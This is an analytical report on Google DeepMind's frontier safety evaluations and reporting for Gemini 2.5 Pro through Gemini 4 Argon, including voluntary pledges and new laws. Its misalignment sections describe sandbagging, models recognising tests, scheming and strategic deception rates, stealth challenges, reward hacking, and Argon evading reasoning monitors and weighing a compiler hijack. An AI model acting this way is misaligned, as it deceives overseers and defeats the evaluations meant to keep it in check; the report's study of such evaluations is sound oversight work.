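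These challenges take place mostly in single sessions, while a model in daily use may draw on memory or a long history of earlier work.

### Weak prompting and hidden ability

A failed test sets only a lower limit on a model's abilities, because someone else might get more out of the model. Better prompting and agent design had greatly improved scores on hacking exercises, and in version 2 of its framework Google lists eliciting abilities as an area for future work. Still, Google did give 2.5 Pro scaffolding and many attempts. Deep Think offers a rough check on whether that was enough. It had new training and far more computing power for each question, yet it passed only one more awareness challenge than 2.5 Pro. If weak prompting had been the main thing holding 2.5 Pro back, one might have expected a larger gain.

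Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability, is a harder problem. Barrett and colleagues point out that the argument becomes circular, because a model that understands its situation well could recognise a test of that understanding and fail on purpose. To rely on a low score, Google would have to assume that the model lacks the ability being tested. The researchers found no argument in the safety case that rules out sandbagging, and no technique for detecting it.

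There are some reasons to doubt that 2.5 Pro failed deliberately. A model that wanted to appear harmless would be unlikely to give itself extra tools in nearly half its attempts at Disabled Tool, or to match humans at Decision Sabotage. Google also reported that 2.5 Pro often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, which suggests that it lacked the ability. However, the spot checks Google describes for these challenges were basic checks that prompts and outputs had the right format. They could find a broken test but were not meant to detect deliberate failure.

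### Models that recognise a test

Evidence has grown since 2025 that models can tell when someone is testing them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often understood their precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better, and that the improvement follows a regular curve. That study used models that anyone can download, so the trend may not hold exactly for Gemini.

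*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* provides more direct evidence for Gemini. It reports that the models sometimes correctly recognise a simulated scenario as a test. When they do, they usually act more safely, but recognising the test occasionally leads them to misbehave.

This matters less for tests in which Google gives the model a devious objective, because the model has been asked to misbehave and its usual good conduct is irrelevant. It could still hold back if it suspected a test of obedience. For example, it might leave a configuration file alone even though it knew how to change it, and Google would record a failure. 2.5 Pro's results on Disabled Tool show that it did not generally hold back.

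Recognising a test is also a form of situational awareness, because whether a conversation is real is among the most useful things a model could know about its setting. Google's challenges do not measure this directly, so a model could fail nearly all of them and still have the part of situational awareness that would most undermine the tests. This gap weakens Google's reliance on limited awareness more than a score of zero on any single challenge supports it, although a model that merely recognises a test is still far from being able to act on that knowledge.

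### What the models tend to do

Google's evidence about propensity came from the outside group that tested the 6 May preview of 2.5 Pro. The group checked whether the model deceived users or developers about its own actions, how well it reasoned in situations where scheming would be to its advantage, and whether it could compromise other language models by overt means.

Google reported in June that the group found the model similarly capable of scheming to the others it had evaluated. The group judged that, in runs where the model did scheme, it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. The group thought minor harms were possible, such as reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

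That argument rests on the model's inability to do harm, and it holds even if Google's own argument about scheming fails. But "similar to other models" is only a comparison, and a model can be typical of a group that is getting more dangerous. Google named neither the group nor the other models and gave no rates, so readers cannot tell how often 2.5 Pro schemed. The finding on propensity is the hardest to make out because Google summarised the results almost entirely in terms of capability.

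A later paper, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, does give rates. It used Gram, an extension of Petri, an automated tool that simulates multi-step tasks for a model. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the automated auditor acted as a red team. Reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The scenarios were artificial, and ordinary use probably presents far fewer situations that encourage misbehaviour.

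Because the rates are not zero, the models' skill at undermining their developers matters. If a hypothetical model tried in 3 per cent of tempting situations and succeeded in 6 per cent of its attempts, it would succeed in about 1 situation in 550. If it tried equally often but succeeded in 50 per cent of its attempts, it would succeed in about 1 situation in 67. Barrett and colleagues note that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful, so developers have good reason to improve them. Those improvements weaken the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to undermine its developers.

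### What the findings changed

The capability results played a small role in both releases. Google cited them as evidence that the models had not reached Level 1, so the results did not trigger a response plan or special monitoring.

It is unclear whether the longer safety case for 2.5 Pro played any part in this. Barrett and colleagues could not tell from Google's documents whether it had informed a deployment decision or was research. Its stated scope is "internal deployment", meaning use within the company, so it was not written to argue for public release.

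The outside group's work came too late for the March launch. It may have reached decision-makers before general availability in June, since Google says it reports external findings as part of its governance processes, but Google did not describe any resulting change to the model or its release.

Google released Deep Think while external testing for deceptive alignment was "still ongoing", according to the model card it published on launch day. It expected that testing to provide more insight into the model's propensities and capabilities. In the meantime it relied on its internal tests, which gave it "confidence" that the model was below the critical level. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case for CBRN risks before the launch, but Google mentions no equivalent for deceptive alignment.

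Reaching Level 1 would not necessarily have stopped either release. Google's rule that a safety case must be approved before general availability covers misuse. For deceptive alignment, Google wrote only that it expected its approach to take "a similar form". In version 3.0, it still treated this domain as tentative and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk at the misalignment levels.

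## Whether Google kept its promises on safety reporting

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, three sets of voluntary rules for AI developers already covered such reports. In April 2025 Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had apparently broken all three, and in August a group of UK lawmakers accused it of breaking one. Google rejected both accusations. No court or regulator enforces these pledges, so the dispute is about what each text required and what the governments behind it wanted to achieve.

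### The three pledges

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made eight commitments to President Biden's administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In commitment 6, the companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include safety evaluations (with tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as a company can responsibly disclose them) and the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment. In commitment 1, they also promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release, with help from independent experts.

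These promises cover only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier, but "current" could mean either July 2023 or the day of each release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the wording changed in September 2023, when eight more companies joined. From then on, the commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

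The commitments covered Gemini 2.5 Pro on every reading of their scope. It was much stronger than the models of 2023, Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and the company later reported marked improvements over Gemini 2.0 Pro. The commitments were also still in effect, because the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the United States had no such regulation in March 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' promises.

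The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 governments agreed in October 2023, calls on developers to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on all new significant releases (action 3). It also calls for internal and independent external testing at several points, particularly before deployment (action 1).

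It is less clear that Google ever promised to follow this code, which the governments offered as voluntary guidance. Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google and other companies had committed to it, but Wang and colleagues write that companies have not signed up to it as they did to some national pledges. Google did take part in the code's reporting scheme. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists the company in the first wave of public reports on 22 April 2025, six days before Google published the dangerous-capability results for 2.5 Pro. Taking part shows that Google accepted the code as a standard, but it is weaker evidence of a promise than a signature would be.

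Google and 15 other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the following year. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both date the summit to February 2024, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May. The online policy archive AGORA has a copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and made eight numbered commitments, of which three matter most here:

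- Commitment I is to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Companies "should also consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent groups or their home governments.
- Commitment VII is to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the earlier commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- Commitment VIII is to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing the risks of their models.

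### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, came out on 29 August. The press reported 60 signatories, and the campaign's page now lists 63. They come from more than ten parties and include members of both houses of Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Two of them are Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, so the number measures political concern. The letter's factual case rests on the timeline PauseAI compiled.

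The lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that Google had released 2.5 Pro without a safety report, that the later model card gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. They said Google had broken commitment VIII.

They also made three requests:

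1. Google should define deployment as the point when the public can use a model.
2. It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent groups involved and say exactly when they tested the model.

The lawmakers wrote in their letter that the first model card appeared a month after the release, but it appeared after 22 days. They also didn't mention the June technical report, in which Google described what the outside groups had tested and found. PauseAI acknowledges the later reports in its timeline, but objects that Google didn't name the testers in them or say whether any government had been involved.

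A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Nolan printed much the same statement. Google told TIME that its outside experts included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March.

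That met part of the third request for one model, five months after its release. Neither article reports an answer from Google about the definition of deployment or the timetable.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his organisation was also worried about other companies but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. xAI's worse reporting does not affect whether Google kept its own promises.

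### Does a preview count as a release?

In April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the report was missing because the model was experimental. That defence fails under the White House commitments, which cover "public releases" whether or not the company has finished the product. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model for free, so it was a public release even though Google called it experimental.

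The G7 code also covers all significant releases. It calls for red-teaming results that bear on a model's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage". Google had by then moved the experimental model from its own staff and chosen testers to the general public, which seems to be the step this phrase describes, though Google could argue that an experimental model is still in development.

The Seoul text gives Google more leeway because it uses the word "deploying" without defining it. Software companies often reserve that word for finished systems that customers rely on. Google's framework likewise ties its firmest rule to general availability. But it defines general availability as public deployment without significant restrictions, which suggests that a public release with restrictions is also deployment.

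Defining deployment as general availability would also defeat the commitment, because a company could let anyone use a preview model for a year without having to assess its risks first. Google, however, said it had tested the model before the experimental release, and it published a model card while the model was still a preview. Both facts make it hard for Google to argue that its promises applied only to finished products.

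### Promises without a deadline

None of the three texts sets a deadline for the report on an individual model. The one deadline in the Seoul commitments is for safety frameworks, which companies had to publish by the next AI summit, in France. Google therefore missed no written deadline when it took 22 days to publish a model card and 34 to publish its dangerous-capability results.

If a promise to publish with no deadline allowed any delay, a company could never break it, because it could always say it would publish later. When a contract sets no date, courts usually require performance within a reasonable time. The pledges are not contracts, but it is sensible to apply the same standard to them. How long is reasonable depends on what the report is for.

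According to the White House text, the purpose of commitment 6 is for people to understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use. They need that information when they start using a model. The March version of 2.5 Pro had been public for 42 days when Google released a revised preview on 6 May, and users had the dangerous-capability results for only the last eight of those days.

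The White House's introduction also points towards earlier publication. It describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and that duty includes publishing the test results. The introduction sets no deadline, because it isn't one of the numbered commitments, but the administration evidently didn't intend for a report to arrive weeks after the product.

Google could justify a delay if it needed the time to remove details that might help an attacker. The White House and Seoul texts both allow companies to withhold such material. But by the end of April Google had published its scores and conclusions, so it did not consider those too dangerous to disclose. If it had finished the tests before the launch, it could have withheld the details and stated then, in a few lines, which thresholds the model had reached.

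The 22-day figure also understates the delay. Commitment 6 covers the results of dangerous-capability tests and adversarial testing, and the 16 April card had neither. The delay in reporting what Google had promised was at least 34 days.

Google told Kahn and Nolan that its policy was to publish one full safety report per model family. The White House commitment is broader and covers every significant release, including significant new models in an existing family. In practice Google has done more than its policy requires. It published a separate model card for Deep Think on the day it released the model, four weeks before the lawmakers wrote their letter. The lawmakers didn't mention this card, though it was the best evidence available that Google could report on time.

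### The UK institute and the other outside testers

Google's statement that the UK AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5 was true, as far as outsiders can tell, but easy to misread. The spokesperson described the checks as part of Google's "development process". Google released 2.5 Pro in March and kept revising it until June, whereas most readers would assume that development ends before release. The institute may have received the model one day or several weeks after the launch, since Google gave no date. Its findings could have influenced the finished version but not the decision to release the model in March.

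The Seoul text probably did not require Google to give the British institute earlier access. Under it, companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. The text also mentions home governments, defined as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is in London. The institute could still count as an independent evaluator, but Google had not promised in that text to use any particular one.

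According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had already agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their models to testing before deployment. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK institute that access. The governments at Seoul therefore had reason to know that companies were slow to hand over unreleased models, but they still settled for the wording "as appropriate".

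Google's dealings with the US AI Safety Institute have had much less attention. In its August statements, Google mentioned only the British institute and did not say whether the US institute ever received 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had shared non-public information with the government and, as of the end of 2024, found it only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements with the US institute. Google may have shared its results privately. But to test Google against the exact words of the Seoul text, the lawmakers would have done better to ask about the US institute.

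Google's position is weakest on Commitment VIII. A company that involves no government can comply, but only by saying so. Google first mentioned outside testers on 28 April, without naming them, and by June it had still not said whether a government was involved. It answered that question on 29 August, 157 days after the release and more than four months after journalists first asked.

Google's best defence is that the commitment concerns how outsiders take part in "the process" of assessing its models in general, so a company can describe its usual practice once rather than for every release. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute, so its general practice was partly known. This is a fair reading of a loosely worded sentence, but not the most natural one. People who want to know who has checked 2.5 Pro can't find out from the fact that a government once tested Gemini 1.5,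 particularly when the arrangements had changed and the institute now received the model after the public did.

The exception for sensitive information doesn't excuse Google either, because it is part of commitment VII, not commitment VIII. Even if it applied to both, Google would have to explain why naming the institute would have been harmful in April but not in August.

### The letter of the pledges and their purpose

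A defender of Google can make a respectable case. The company says it tested the model before anyone outside could use it. It then published a model card, the dangerous-capability results and, on the day the model became generally available, a long technical report. (Nolan mistakenly says that report came months after the full version.) Google also hired outside specialists and reported what they found. It did all this although no text set a deadline, and the model turned out to be below every critical capability level.

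The case against Google rests on the purpose of the pledges, which governments accepted in place of laws so that outsiders could check a company's judgement while the answer could still make a difference. In March 2025 nobody outside Google could do that, because the public had no results and the UK institute did not have the model. People learned only afterwards, from Google, that the model was safe enough. The outside findings that Google later published came from the 6 May version, although some groups may have started testing earlier, since Google had already mentioned outside testers in April.

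In its timeline, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of commitment I, but of explicitly violating commitment VIII. That distinction is more careful than the open letter, and it is roughly right.

| Clause | Did Google break the wording? | Did it defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| White House 1: external red-teaming of major releases | Not clearly, because outside groups did test the model and the text sets no date | Yes for the March release, if no outside group had tested that version |
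| White House 6: a report on each significant release | Only if one reads in a reasonable time limit | Yes, for 34 days |
| G7 action 3: transparency reports | No, because the text is guidance | Yes, for 34 days |
| Seoul I: assess risks before deployment | Probably not, if Google's account of its tests is complete | Partly, because the UK institute came in too late |
| Seoul VII: public transparency | Not clearly, because the text sets no date | Yes, until the end of April |
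| Seoul VIII: explain the part outsiders play | Yes, on the most natural reading, until 29 August | Yes |

Google can fairly be accused of breaking one clause of its pledges and of defeating the purpose of nearly all of them. Whether it broke the other clauses is debatable, in large part because of how the pledges were worded. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and had two people independently score 16 companies. The scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, and the researchers name the commitments' ambiguous wording as a main cause.

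Google scored 76.7 per cent in that exercise, behind only OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence stops at December 2024, three months before Google released 2.5 Pro, so the score does not show whether that release met the same standard. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has complied. The three requests in the lawmakers' letter would do this for Google, because anyone could check a date or a list of names.

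### What the law now requires

Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. The UK had seemed likely to introduce it. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to stay closer to the Trump administration. The European Union, California and New York have since gone further than the UK.

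| Rule | Applies from | What a developer owes at release | A 22-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | A safety report to the EU's AI Office | One working day too late, even with the longest extension |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A public report | A violation from the first day |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A public report | A violation from the first day, once the law applies |

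None of these rules covered the release of 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google released Deep Think one day before the European duties began, and models on the EU market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the EU AI Act, a free experimental preview released to the general public would count as placing a model on the market, which the Act defines as first supplying it for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not the developer charges. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must test for severe risks and document the results. The Act does not itself require them to publish those results.

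The code of practice for general-purpose models sets out the details. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Google has done so. Under the chapter on safety and security, a signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it places the model on the market. It can take up to 15 working days longer if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report without undue delay. Sixteen working days passed between 25 March and 16 April 2025, so Google would have missed even the extended deadline, and the card it published then would have contained far too little information.

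European users would not necessarily have learned more, though, because signatories send the full report to the regulator and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code sets no deadline for publishing it. The code is stricter than the Seoul text on outside testing. It requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

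California's law comes closest to what the critics of 2.5 Pro wanted. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all this. Had the law applied, Google's card of 16 April would not have met these requirements, and Google would have been in violation until at least 28 April.

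The same duty applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model, so one report per model family would not be enough. Deep Think, with its new training and very different results, would almost certainly have needed its own report.

Google's "experimental" defence would probably be hard to sustain in California. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others, with an exception for access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google did want feedback on 2.5 Pro, but a court would probably doubt that hundreds of millions of users were given access mainly to test it. The exception fits a trial with selected testers much better.

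It is also unclear whether 2.5 Pro would count as a frontier model under California's law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Google has not published the figure for 2.5 Pro. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Google, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The more effective sanction is probably that a late report would now be unlawful, whereas in 2025 a spokesperson could dismiss the complaint as inaccurate.

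New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act requires a similar report no later than deployment, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It changes little about timing for Google, since a report published in time for California would also meet New York's deadline.

The new laws do much more to meet the lawmakers' first two requests than the third. They tie reporting duties to the moment when others can use the model, and California and New York require the public report by then. California also requires a company to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the company need not name them or give the dates of their tests, and it can lawfully report that there were none. None of the three laws requires Google to give the UK AI Security Institute a model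 before the public gets it.

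## How Google reported on Gemini 3 and later models

In August 2025 Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. That November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated in one sentence that later analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. Google did not describe the analysis or specify which definition of the level it had used, although it had rewritten the definition in September. The sentence comes before the results under the new framework, so it probably refers to the old definition.

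Google also began publishing its model cards sooner. The table covers the three main models Google released after Deep Think. Gemini 4 Argon is the first of a new generation.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 18 November 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 30 September 2026, to selected cyber defenders |
| Model card | 18 November 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
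| Full safety report | November 2025 | None; the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report | October 2026 |
| Longest possible delay | None for the card, 12 days for the report | None for the card | 13 days for the card, counted from the first outside access |
| CBRN | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching the critical level for biological information |
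| Cyber | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching the critical level |
| Misalignment | Passed 3 of 11 awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges; critical levels not reached | Much better on three awareness challenges; below the alert threshold | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching a new, lower level for stealth and awareness |
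| Outside testing disclosed | Unnamed groups in every domain | None on severe risks | Independent tests on CBRN, cyber and manipulation; a voluntary US government process |

### When the reports appeared

The delays are upper limits because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index gives only the date on which Google last published or changed each card. A card that Google last changed on launch day cannot have been late. But the index gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and doesn't show that the first card came out in April, 22 days after the model. The index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, this is because Google released that model only as an experimental one. Google first gave the same reason for the missing report on 2.5 Pro.

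Google published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) on time, but put much less in it than in the report on the model's predecessor. The card has nine pages, and readers have to look up details of the tests and safeguards in the Gemini 3 Pro report, which describes an older, weaker model. In July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed that report as the only full safety report. This fits the company's policy of publishing one full report per model family, which leaves readers without a full report on a later model even when it is stronger.

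Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro for 2026 but moved on to Gemini 4. In the meantime, it released several smaller Flash models, each with its own model card. The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, says the company had "recently strengthened" its safeguards against severe risks, and refers readers to the previous Flash card for more about the model's limitations.

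Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page report for Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) had announced the model on 30 September. The first users were members of Google's Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners access to its strongest cyber models. Google said it would give trusted defenders the model without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The card followed on 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety.

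Some outside organisations may therefore have used an unguarded Argon for up to 13 days before the public could read that it might be approaching the critical cyber level. This is a much smaller problem than the 2.5 Pro release, when hundreds of millions of people had the model before they could read the report on it. Defenders also benefit from finding flaws before attackers get the same tool. Paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were due to get access next, so the general public may still have got the report no later than the model.

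### A new definition of the CBRN level

Under version 2 of the framework, a model reached CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Since version 3, published on 22 September 2025, the level has required uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in Google's reference scenarios, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google still measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

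Covering better-equipped attackers makes the level easier to reach. The second change can make it harder, because expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. Under the old wording, two experts who agree that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success could both have called this a substantial increase in ability. They might well disagree about whether the model reaches the level under the new wording, because the added harm also depends on how likely the attacker was to succeed without the model.

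That is an improvement, since a release decision should depend on the added harm. But the verdict now depends on an estimate that Google's experts had disagreed about for Deep Think. Google concedes in the Gemini 3 Pro report that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because it lacks historical data, and it does not give a number for "severe scale".

The new definition also makes alerts harder to compare across models. Deep Think triggered a CBRN alert in August. Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger one in November, although it scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology. Its score on the virology test did not change significantly. Google attributes the lack of an alert to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The lack of an alert therefore does not show that Gemini 3 Pro knew less than Deep Think.

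Google also had better evidence by then. Experts again played attackers, but now they compared the model's help at each stage with a prepared summary of what someone could find on the internet. They found minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains, mostly time saved in gathering public information. An outside group reported that the model might save trained users time but gave less trained users minimal help, and sometimes hindered them. Another group rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades. Google judged both findings consistent with its own.

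The report also draws on preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped to fund. Novices attempted physical laboratory tasks with either internet access alone or help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google lacked this kind of evidence when it assessed Deep Think in August. It counts the trial among the results that show no evidence of dangerous uplift, but gives no figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also weaker than both Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, so a null result for it is only indirect evidence about them.

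In February 2026 Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode. Google described the model's information as "highly accurate and actionable", whereas it had called Gemini 3 Pro's "accurate and occasionally actionable". The model stayed below the alert threshold because its instructions for critical stages were still not novel or complete enough. As with 2.5 Pro, Google's argument depends on a few bottlenecks that the model does not help anyone get past.

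As late as July 2026, Google's Helen King told Axios that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate safeguards. In the October report on Argon, Google no longer simply reported "not reached". *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi's review of the model card and the report, quotes the report's executive summary, in which Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for biological information. This is a weaker finding than the one on Deep Think, which might already have been at that level. By November 2025 Google had a formal category for models like Deep Think, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level), and promised to treat them accordingly. "Approaching" falls somewhere between an alert and that category, but the summary does not make clear where.

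### Cyber tests with a floor and a ceiling

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on Google's cyber benchmark, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Some of the improvement may have come from giving Gemini 3 Pro more time for each attempt and letting it search the web, though it had fewer attempts at each challenge (75, compared with 100 for 2.5 Pro). It found unintended shortcuts on two challenges. Google counted both challenges as solved after its experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

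A benchmark can measure little further progress once a model scores 11 out of 12 on it. Google had anticipated this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each a simulated attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below Cyber Uplift Level 1.

But the level is about how much a model helps human attackers, and a model can help a lot without completing an attack alone. If an attack has ten equally expensive stages and a model can do nine of them, the model would score zero on the new challenge but cut the attacker's cost tenfold, which was the threshold for the critical level under version 2. Google had made a similar point about its older exercises. Its experts review the results before reaching a verdict and may have seen that the model failed early, but Google has not published how far the model got.

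Version 3 dropped the tenfold figure and defined the level by additional expected harm at severe scale, as it did the CBRN level. Google still estimates costs. For more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, it asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. Without the tenfold figure, outsiders have no number to compare a benchmark score with, and publishing even a rough version of these estimates would let them judge what a score means.

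Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor but still below the critical level. Its Deep Think mode did considerably worse once Google took computing costs into account, and did not appear more capable even with a large budget. Parallel reasoning had nearly doubled Gemini 2.5's score on Olympiad mathematics, so its benefits evidently vary widely by subject. About a year and a half after 2.5 Pro triggered the first cyber alert, Google could not rule out that a later model, Argon, was approaching the critical level.

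### Harmful manipulation

In version 3, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level, which it calls exploratory, for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. As with the other misuse levels, the misuse must result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then compared how much people's opinions changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The chatbot was more effective than the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective.

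The largest effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 per cent of flashcard readers changed their minds, about 47 per cent of chatbot users would do so at that ratio. Google considered this result below the alert threshold. The effect is large for a conversation with a stranger, but the critical level also requires severe harm, which a survey about donations and petitions cannot measure.

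### Misalignment is no longer a critical level of its own

Version 2 had a deceptive alignment domain with two critical levels. In version 3, Google renamed the domain misalignment and treated its approach to the domain as exploratory. In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, Google removed the second level and turned the first into a "Tracked Capability Level", a new category for harm that is significant but not severe. Its wording barely changed, and it still concerns a model that might significantly undermine human control.

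Classifying this as significant but not severe loosens the rule in one respect, because only critical levels require a safety case. The rule is stricter in another respect. Under version 3, Google had set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, whereas a model that reaches the tracked level now requires periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk use inside Google. The severe levels are now under AI research, where Google keeps two critical levels, one for greatly accelerating AI progress and one for automating a team's work.

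Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, the same totals as Deep Think. Google also looked for sandbagging, which the published safety case for 2.5 Pro had not ruled out. Its staff read transcripts and found clear signs of awareness that the environment was artificial. In one stealth challenge, the model considered whether to "sandbag" by giving up its secret goal, then chose to pursue the goal. Google found no case of deliberate underperformance, which gives some reassurance, but only if the model writes down what it intends.

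Unnamed outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's specialists accepted that such behaviour could affect users in rare real situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. As with 2.5 Pro, the safety argument relied on low scores in these two areas, but there was now stronger evidence that the model would sometimes deceive.

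Scores rose three months later, when Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. All three concern limits in the model's own set-up, such as how much text it can write. Barrett and colleagues had objected that most of the challenges overlap, and if they do, a model would be expected to improve on several at once. Google judged that the model was below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were inconsistent.

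Scores on AI research tasks also rose. On RE-Bench, where 1 equals the reference solution, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human reference. Google still placed both models below its alert threshold. For Argon, Google also assessed how far AI had automated the company's own research. According to the headings in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though some components were "getting automated" with humans still involved.

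Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the tracked level for stealth and awareness. Zvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models and can often evade monitors that read its written reasoning, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. In one passage he quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Good behaviour that depends on fear of exposure gives little assurance about how a model would act if it thought it was unobserved.

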